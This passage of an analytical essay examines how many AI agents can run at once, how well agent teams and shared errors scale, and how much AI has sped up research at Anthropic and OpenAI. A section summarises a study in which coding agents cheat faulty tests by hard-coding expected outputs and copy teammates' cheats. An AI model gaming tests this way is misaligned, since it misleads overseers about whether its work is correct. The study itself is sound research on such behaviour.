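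A year later, Li and Bye (2026) returned to the question for Epoch AI in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, to estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound for cheap models at nearly two billion. These figures cover the whole industry, while the earlier seven million covers only OpenAI, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the number is growing. Slow construction of data centres could delay the chips' use.

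Token counts can overstate how much work agents do, because agents spend most of their tokens rereading. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports a finding from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, that more than 85% of its agents' tokens came from text they had already processed. Counting all of those tokens as work would overstate the new work almost sevenfold. Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion avoids this problem because it counts only tokens GPT-5 wrote. But Epoch AI checked that figure against 35 trillion tokens a day at Google, which included tokens Google's models read, so the check is weaker than it looks.

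### Expensive experts

The number of copies also depends on how well each one has to work. Models often do better when they use more inference compute, for instance by reasoning for longer. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* that the first systems to match top experts may therefore be few and very expensive to run. Earlier estimates suggested that the computing power used to train such a system could run tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents.

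Greenblatt's own rough calculation gives the equivalent of 20,000 top experts. OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on computing when he wrote. If that tripled every year, the company would be spending about $15 million an hour after three years. He supposed that a top expert costs $300 an hour and that the first AI to match one costs ten times as much. The budget would then pay for 5,000 AIs at a time. Because they could work around the clock, they would do the work of 20,000 experts.

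HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that makes it much easier to break. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, about 67 million times less. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but users would need keys twice as long for the same security, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

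Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, or some $1,700 an hour. That is five to six times the hourly cost Greenblatt assumed for a human expert. A budget of $15 million an hour would pay for almost 9,000 such projects at once, which is a lot of cryptography research but far short of a workforce of millions.

The price per hour is probably the wrong figure for judging whether the work was expensive, though. An employer could hire a $300-an-hour expert for about eight weeks for $100,000, but two years of review had not found this weakness. However, that sum covers one success, and a fair comparison would also include the cost of projects that found nothing. The $100,000 also paid for several agents working together, so each copy cost less than $1,700 an hour.

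Greenblatt didn't expect such scarcity to last. Roughly a year and a half after OpenAI trained GPT-4, GPT-4o mini was about as capable and a hundred times cheaper, which is about a twentyfold fall in cost each year. If costs fell fiftyfold a year, 20,000 expert equivalents would become a million in one year. He told a reader that a scarcity of three months or less seemed plausible, but he thinks even a short one would matter. By the time expert-level work became cheap, the same company could spend heavily on each task and get a small number of systems well above expert level.

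One reader objected that counting "human equivalents" hides what AI is relatively good at. By the time a system is 10% better than people at difficult conceptual work, it might be ten times better at work that many copies can do in parallel. Greenblatt agreed that this was possible and defended the count as a lower bound for systems that beat experts at everything. The count isn't a lower bound for today's agents, because they don't beat experts at everything.

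### Teams on divisible and sequential work

Most of these calculations treat a million copies as a million workers whose output simply adds up. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, tested this assumption on a small scale. It compared single agents with teams of up to four on six kinds of task, using nine models from three companies. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In others, a coordinator divided the work, the agents discussed it among themselves, or both. Teams and single agents had equal computing budgets. The table gives average success rates.

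| Kind of task | One agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among several agents. One can read a company's filings while another follows news about regulation and a third looks at the company's operations, and a coordinator combines their findings. A single agent with the same budget worked through these sources one after another and didn't examine any of them in enough depth.

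In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third crafted the wall. Only the crafting was necessary, and messages between the agents used up computation needed for planning.

Averaged over all tasks and types of team, the effect was close to zero. Kim, Gu and colleagues also estimated that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If so, teams would stop being useful on any given task as models improved. The table fits this estimate only loosely. Teams gained a little on office tasks, where a single agent already scored 63%, but almost nothing on command-line tasks, where it scored 34%. How well a task can be divided among agents seems to matter more than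 how well a single agent does on it.

Because the budgets were equal, this is a fair test of how to use a fixed amount of computing, but a poor guide to what happens when a company has spare computing and adds a thousand more copies. The researchers also mainly measured success, not speed, so a team that does no better than one agent may still finish sooner.

Large teams have to limit how much their members talk to each other. If every agent can message every other, a team of $n$ has

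$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible conversations. That is six for a team of four and about 450,000 for a team of 950. Software managers have known a version of this problem since 1975, when Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that efficiency doesn't rise in proportion to the number of agents in unstructured teams either, and that a fixed structure for coordination keeps the overhead down.

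The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had such a structure in their shared map of theorems. The later team of 1,000 agents finished about nine times faster than the first team, and was 20 times as large if the first team had 50 agents. That is a good speedup for such a large team, though the later team may also have used a better model.

### Shared mistakes

Extra copies are much less useful for catching errors if they tend to make the same ones. Suppose that each of $n$ copies estimates some quantity, and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of $\rho$. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

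$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, 950 copies are worth about five independent estimates, and a million copies are still worth only five.

Even models from different companies share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second set of answers from 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

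Some of this agreement may come from the tests rather than the models. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both give the true answer and be counted as sharing an error. Such questions make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as it improves. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because a similar pattern appeared when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job advertisements.

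They also simulated a labour market in which each firm picks a model at random and interviews the quarter of applicants that the model rates highest. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used the models, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but the 20 firms were clearly getting far fewer than 20 separate opinions.

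Shared mistakes also make it harder to use one model to check another's work. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used a model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Copies of one model are presumably more alike than models from different companies, though this study didn't measure that.

Copies sometimes differ in useful ways, because a model's output has a random element and each copy sees different material. In the HAWK project, two agents looked into the idea that led to the attack. One dismissed it too early as infeasible, but the other found a way to exploit it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that it worked. A majority vote before that would have tied, but a search needs only one copy to get something right, provided the others don't talk it out of the idea.

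### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents that read each other's work can also pick up new faults. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. One test for each problem was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, or it could break its instructions and cheat by writing code that merely produced the answer the test expected.

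When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Once a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of the increase came from the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence included, 44% of single agents cheated before seeing anyone else do so. Adding one cheat to the record raised the rate from 44% to 96% for the OpenAI model that Vaid used most, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

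Catching the cheats didn't stop agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record copied it, although nearly all the cheats were labeled "rejected". A rejected cheat doesn't give an agent permission to cheat, but it still shows a way to pass a test that honest code can't pass.

The largest experiments used networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. The share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In smaller teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and a second warning reduced it to two. Warnings were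 much less effective once the record had marked a cheat as accepted.

The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. The habit largely disappeared when a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Restarting copies may therefore be an easy precaution, and one that a human team with bad habits can't take.

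These results come from one kind of task with a deliberately broken test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But another group of researchers found that its predecessor, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so it's too early to call any company's models immune. The main lesson for large teams is that agents with a low error rate on their own won't necessarily have a low one when they work together.

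### The search by 950 agents

The clearest recent example of many copies working together on real data comes from biology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) described a search for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Researchers also first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial immune system behind modern gene editing, as a strange repeating pattern in DNA.

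Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that conventional programs can search the databases, but only for features that someone has specified in advance. An expert can notice other oddities, but can't look at billions of sequences. The researchers wanted to know whether agents could notice such oddities while searching as many sequences as a program can.

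About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that they searched more than 200,000 of the enzymes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, they picked out 3,500 and narrowed these down to 20. One agent noticed a long series of repeats while reading the DNA around an odd-looking enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. It investigated the repeats and filed a report for the human scientists, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

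Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, while 950 agents working for 21 hours add up to almost 20,000, about 40 times as many. The comparison is rough, since a scientist would probably examine fewer candidates, but it suggests that the agents' advantage was finishing within a day rather than using each agent's time efficiently.

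Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same systems for four years. He first came across them in 2022, and a company he advised included the enzymes in a patent application in 2023, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). His team hadn't published its findings, but he had shared drafts and analyses with Claude while using it for his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed many people in the field knew about the systems.

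Anthropic replied that it didn't know of any earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. It accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and says that Claude's contribution was to spot the repeats beside it. Mestre says his team had found the repeats more than a year earlier. He doesn't allege deliberate copying and can't show that his work reached the model. He thinks it more likely that human knowledge and direction contributed more to the search than Anthropic's description suggests.

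Specialists therefore already knew of the finding, though it hadn't been published. This matters a great deal for scientific credit, but much less for whether running many copies helps. If the agents started with only a general request and five example enzymes, they found in a day something that experts considered worth years of study, even if someone else had found it first. If Mestre's suspicion is right and people steered them towards it, the search was much narrower than it appears and is weaker evidence. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the exact prompts, which would help to settle the question.

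Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that AI excels at needle-in-a-haystack searches because it can quickly follow a very large number of unproductive paths. He also noted that experts were directing it, as four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

### Where numbers are already an advantage

Running many copies already gives AI systems a superhuman advantage in searches that can be split into separate parts and whose results are easy to check. Formal proofs are the best example. Attacks on ciphers also fit when a program can run the attack and recover a key. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, reports that the HAWK attack did this on a weakened version that the scheme's designers had provided as a challenge, and that it combined well-known tools and required no fundamentally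 new mathematics. Many copies are well suited to trying such combinations. The DNA search also fits up to the point where it produced a list of 20 candidates, but biologists still have to find out in a laboratory what the enzymes do.

No employer could hire 950 trained biologists for a single day and give them all the same instructions at once. Human institutions do large searches over years, with people they must first recruit and train. Size alone doesn't make the AI teams superhuman, since human organisations can be much larger than 950 people.

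The advantage is small or absent when each step depends on the one before, as in the Minecraft tasks, because extra copies have nothing to do until the previous step is finished. It is also unreliable for questions of judgement, where a thousand copies may agree for the same bad reason. Because of these weaknesses, these teams are still far from Bostrom's collective superintelligence.

The number of people who can check results already limits much research. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic says the model took about a week, and two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. At that rate, one team of agents producing a result every week would keep about eight researchers busy checking its work, and ten teams would need 80. Specialists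 would presumably work faster, but there are few of them. Until machines can do more of the checking, a company that doubles its number of agents on such problems will mostly increase the number of results waiting to be checked.

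## Whether speed and numbers already accelerate AI research

AI companies give their own researchers the newest models first and record how they use them. AI research is therefore the best-documented case of large numbers of agents working on a job for which they still lack some of the necessary abilities. If the research has sped up anyway, the agents' speed and numbers have begun to matter before they match human researchers. Most of the evidence comes from figures OpenAI released in September 2026 and from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November.

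### Agents in OpenAI's research organisation

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time (24.8 hours) for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure adds up the running time of all agents, including those started by other agents. It doesn't measure how much useful work the agents did. One agent may write a program in ten minutes that would take a person all day, while another may spend three hours on an idea that fails.

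Agent use is also very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At $150 an hour, $600 would pay for half a day of human work and $7,000 for almost six days. A minority of heavy users probably accounts for much of the 3.1 figure.

Researchers were also running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the data began in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had grown a lot over the same period, and more chips allow more experiments even without agents. Chips also seem to be scarce. When security rules restricted work on the Astra model in August, its share of the computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply, and within a week other models were using about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers who think of experiments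 faster may therefore just wait longer to run them.

Agents did more of every kind of research work in August than in January, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the text they produced. That is only limited evidence that agents do little planning, because a one-sentence decision may end a project with thousands of lines of code. But OpenAI also reports that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

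The clearest sign that speed and numbers already help researchers is a small change at OpenAI. Several teams there held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. An agent can save a researcher time without being a better engineer than a colleague, because it's available immediately and can help everyone at once.

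OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures but doesn't estimate how much less. The figures mostly measure research inputs, so they can't show how much research output has increased.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the output directly. Its staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and data on computing power, the efficiency of training methods and spending on agents, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

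METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic also turned down a few requests for data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that details of what drives the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

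METR concluded that in October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes new, unreleased Anthropic models.

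METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers this number very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic's research would have moved at 1.2 times its earlier pace without that contribution, so AI would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. The full effect could be larger, because researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

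Most of this help came from AI assisting people. METR heard from Anthropic that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part, though it saw signs that they would soon matter more. McCandlish, whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

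Anthropic's published estimates of how much AI had accelerated research were lower than METR's, even though Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and a reader might suspect it of wanting to look fast. In August, its risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also read a private version and thought the public one understated the acceleration.

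### Why staff say 12 and METR says 2

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight, because respondents had put little effort into them and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

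People can also be wrong about whether AI makes them faster or slower. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Part of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools, which is not a problem at Anthropic, but the developers still mistook a slowdown for a speedup.

Even if the employees are right, 12 and 2 can both hold. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and doesn't affect the rest. Amdahl's law then gives

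$$\frac{1}{0.45+\frac{0.55}{12}} \approx 2.0$$

If AI sped up the same 55% of the work by a factor of six, the overall pace would be 1.85 times as fast. Doubling the speedup employees report, from six to 12, would therefore add only 9% to the overall pace, and no speedup of that 55% could raise it above about 2.2 times. If AI instead did 65% of the work at 12 times the speed, the overall pace would be about 2.5 times as fast. The 55% is only an illustration, since nobody has published the real share.

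The amount of code gives another way to estimate the gain. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, worked out what it would imply for a researcher's total output. In the simplest version of his model, output is

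$$Y = q_n^{\,\beta}\, q_o^{\,1-\beta}$$

where $q_n$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ the amount of all other work, and $\beta$ the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With $\beta = 0.5$ and no help on other work, eight times as much code multiplies output by $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8.

This estimate hardly depends on how well code can replace other research work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers have little use for more of it and shift their time elsewhere. AI would then have to make coding 23 times faster to produce the eightfold increase, and total output would rise 2.75-fold. If code is a good replacement, researchers would spend most of their day on it, so a 4.8-fold speedup would be enough, and total output would rise 2.91-fold.

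The quality of the code matters more. The 2025 trial suggested, very roughly, that people write 1.83 times as many lines for the same job when they use AI. Allowing for this, and for AI helping less with high-stakes code, reduces the gain to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers also use AI to produce things they would never have made by hand. For example, METR staff have had agents diagram how the tasks in a project depend on each other, and redo all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Someone who does such a job 20 times faster may honestly report an enormous speedup, even though the job barely advances the research. Kwa's final estimate is a gain of around 2.5 from coding agents.

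| What increased | Factor | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of their own productivity, October 2026 | 12 | Working without AI |
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 2024 |
| A researcher's output, as Kwa infers it from the code | About 2.5 | Before coding agents |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 | The earlier growth rate |

Faster researchers still need computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is

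$$S = L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is the speedup of the researchers' labour and $C$ is the increase in computing power. If computing power stays the same, doubling the pace requires researchers to become 3.5 times as productive. A true 12-fold gain across all their work would make research 3.9 times faster.

In April, Anthropic assumed a much weaker link. Its staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt disagrees and expects a 40-fold speedup of labour to do much more. If a 40-fold gain only doubled the pace, and the relationship had the same form as Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold gain would make research just 1.6 times faster. METR's estimate lies between the two results,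 so it can't show which view of the bottleneck is right unless someone also measures how productive the researchers really are.

### Acceleration before full automation

METR's findings count against treating parity with humans as the threshold to watch. Agents at OpenAI do little of the planning and those at Anthropic mostly assist people, yet the pace of research at Anthropic has apparently doubled. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

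The result surprised people who had thought carefully about the question. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted an overall speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the announcement of Mythos Preview, estimated that research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI was about 1.6 times faster. That would have made research as a whole at most 1.3 times faster by Greenblatt's formula. METR is therefore unlikely to have simply found what it expected.

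If METR is roughly right, Anthropic has probably reached Carl Shulman's threshold for an intelligence explosion, a 50 to 100% gain in researchers' productivity. As he expected, the AI systems that produced this gain still have serious weaknesses, since they depend on people to choose the research.

Reaching the threshold leaves open what happens next. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. METR found no evidence of limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its current view. If the 55% example is roughly accurate, a much larger acceleration would also require agents to take over more of the work, including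 choosing what to try.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from speed and numbers. Anthropic's models became more capable during the same year, and a model that programs better helps even if it's no faster. The redactions removed details that might have separated these causes. OpenAI's data suggest that numbers contribute, since its researchers increasingly run four or more agents at once, but they don't show how much the extra agents add.

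### What easily checked benchmarks can miss

All of METR's headline figures are for well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Companies can train models directly on such tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to tasks that are easy to grade.

METR's *Notes* also reports that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the automatic tests on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. Test scores therefore overstate how useful a model is at a given time. They exaggerate the growth rate only if the gap between passing a test and doing usable work has widened, which these results don't show.

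Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in several measures of AI ability, around when reasoning models appeared in 2024. It also warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A new training method can therefore speed up benchmark gains without AI doing much of the research. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, which makes its 80% estimate for the present harder for outsiders to assess.

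Anthropic's growth during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may also have been unusually low, according to METR's list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. If it was 20% below the company's normal rate, the measured acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR also says it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates have increased again recently and the index has sometimes risen less than the models' real-world effects. The size of the acceleration also depends on the index's scale, which has no natural unit.

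Agents working alone have had more modest results on a small but real research problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) gave agents a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds to improve on. A further 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but they were better value than people only up to a budget of at most $3,000, which is enough for little more than a 1% improvement.

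This result is weak evidence against a twofold speedup at Anthropic. The test used older models than the best ones Anthropic had in October, and the agents worked alone, while most of Anthropic's gain came from people and AI working together. METR also notes that its setup ran many experiments inefficiently, though it doubts a better one would have raised the maximum improvement much. The result fits the finding that AI mostly assists, and it suggests that people still contribute something important.

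It seems likely that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, but it is much less certain that AI has doubled the pace or that the speedup applies to every kind of ability. Doubts about the benchmarks mostly weaken the claim that the gain is broad. AI could have had almost no effect only if the estimates from code were also badly wrong and something other than AI and training compute explained nearly all of the faster growth in scores.

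### Measurements that would settle it

To test whether the acceleration is broad, researchers could give Anthropic's models from 2024 to 2026 the same tasks that no program can grade, such as writing a research plan or judging which of several experiments to fund. Experts would score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If quality rose about twice as fast after October 2025 as before, the acceleration would extend beyond easily checked work. If quality kept rising at the old rate while the index sped up, the critics would be right about the benchmarks.

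Computing power is a better unit than index points. A company could report how much training compute it needs to reach a fixed level of ability, and how quickly that amount falls. If the amount used to fall to a third of its previous level each year and now falls to a ninth, the company makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. It could publish this ratio without revealing its methods. It should fix the tasks in advance and include some that are hard to grade, or the measure would have the same weakness as the index.

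Neither measurement would show that AI was the cause. METR would ideally compare people working with and without AI, but such experiments are hard to organise, and in a recent attempt many developers were unwilling to give up the tools. A company could instead delay access to each new internal model by a month for randomly chosen teams, then compare how much the delayed teams and the others improved training or saved computing power, not just how many lines of code they wrote. Since the delayed teams would still have the previous model, the difference would show the gain from each new model, and the company could add up these gains over several releases.

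Records of how researchers spend their time would help explain the gap between 12 and 2 by showing how much of the work AI speeds up, and whether the rest is thinking, meetings or waiting for chips. If the rest is mostly waiting, even an agent with excellent judgement would speed up research only modestly, unless it also found ways to learn more from each experiment.

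## Whether AI abilities will become more even

AI has apparently sped up research at Anthropic while people still do some of the most important work. Other fields might speed up one at a time, as AI becomes good enough at what each requires. Or AI's remaining weaknesses might disappear at about the same time. AI would then reach parity with people at one recognisable moment, and its speed and numbers would take effect in most fields at once.

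How noticeable that moment would be depends on how easily people can divide up jobs. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, treats a job as $n$ tasks and multiplies together how well each one goes. If every task goes to whichever is better at it, the person (with skill $q^{H}_i$) or the AI (with skill $q^{AI}_i$), the output is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\max\{q^{H}_i,\,q^{AI}_i\}$$

Suppose a job has three tasks, and its output is the product of the skills applied to them. A person has a skill of 1 at each task, while an AI has a skill of 2 at two of them and 0.25 at the third. Either could do the whole job with an output of 1, but if the person takes over the AI's weak task, the output is 4. When the AI's weak skill later rises to 1, the output of the divided job stays at 4, while the output of a job that can't be divided rises from 1 to 4. Coey thinks companies will have strong reasons to make jobs easier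 to divide, which would spread the gains out over time. The model leaves out speed, however, and removing the person from a divided job could still make it much faster, as Amdahl's law shows.

### Toner's four reasons

In her 2025 talk, Toner gave four reasons to think that AI's abilities may stay uneven even as they improve.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, works best when a program can score those answers, as in mathematics and coding. Other tasks are hard to check. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail. Toner gives the example of planning a child's summer around camps of different lengths, their reviews and where the child's friends are going. Parents manage this, but it is hard to score. Marcus adds in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that developers can generate as many mathematics problems with correct answers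 as they like, but can't do the same for the open-ended world.

Some context is hard to write down. A model can read a program's entire code as text. But a colleague of Toner's who manages research finances at Georgetown University has to use several awkward websites and know which guidance is out of date and whom to phone for an exception. An AI system built to do this at Georgetown would probably have to start again at another university.

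An AI system that is dependable in one setting can be useless in another where people are trying to defeat it. The Go program KataGo was superhuman against ordinary opponents but lost to an attacker that had studied it. Agents on the open web and military systems also face adversaries, while an AI that helps a chemist plan an experiment does not.

Finally, some work is physical. Robots can already mix and measure materials in certain kinds of research. But Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts, works out why they fail and builds new ones. On her last visit, he had taped a takeaway container to his equipment. She doubts that an AI system without such experience could advise him over a video call as well as a senior scientist.

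The fourth reason already looks weaker than it did in 2025. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, is good at controlling robots directly. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that it painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm and briefly led a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models. Astra still pauses for seconds between movements, which is far too slow for most robotic work. Marcus had warned a month earlier that success in mathematics need not carry over to other abilities. Astra's skill with robots counts somewhat against this warning, since some of its abilities did improve together, even if mathematics was not the cause.

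### Repair by automated research

People who expect AI abilities to become more even often argue that AI only has to automate AI research, because it could then find and remove its own weaknesses. Toner accepts that they may be right.

The argument is most convincing for weaknesses that researchers can measure. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) that AI improves fastest where training data and tests are plentiful. Text on the internet records what people concluded but rarely how they noticed a mistake or changed their approach. Mineault and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025 for a web app with three chess endgames to practise. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but most often filled it with invalid positions, even though the app already included a chess library that could have checked them. Mineault and colleagues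 also found that the tests AI companies publish with new models mostly leave out abilities such as monitoring one's own work, so the companies may not see what they need to fix.

Automated researchers would face the same obstacle. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful. If that remains true, automated research would speed up progress on abilities that already have good tests and could make AI more uneven for a while. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its model, a fixed training budget spent mostly on some abilities leaves others behind unless the abilities overlap or developers deliberately train the weak ones. The paper includes no experiments, and the result follows fairly directly from its assumptions.

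However, METR also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Coey doubts that scientific taste will be an exception. People probably evolved it much as they evolved face recognition and social understanding, and AI has made steady progress on both. He thinks AI might reproduce Einstein's 1905 discoveries while the best human salespeople still outsell it.

Automated research seems least likely to fix AI's lack of context and its vulnerability to adversaries. A better model can generate more questions, but someone at Georgetown still has to answer them. Attackers can also use better AI, and in the Go experiments they beat defenders with a small fraction of the defenders' computing power.

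### The jaggedness index over time

Morris and colleagues propose tracking their jaggedness index from one model to the next. The index is the standard deviation of a model's scores relative to people (its $z$-scores). With only two tasks, this is half the distance between the two scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 3 Pro, on the mathematics competition and the visual puzzles, that gives

$$J_{2.5}=\frac{1.99-(-1.02)}{2}\approx 1.50 \qquad J_{3}=\frac{2.29-0.47}{2}= 0.91$$

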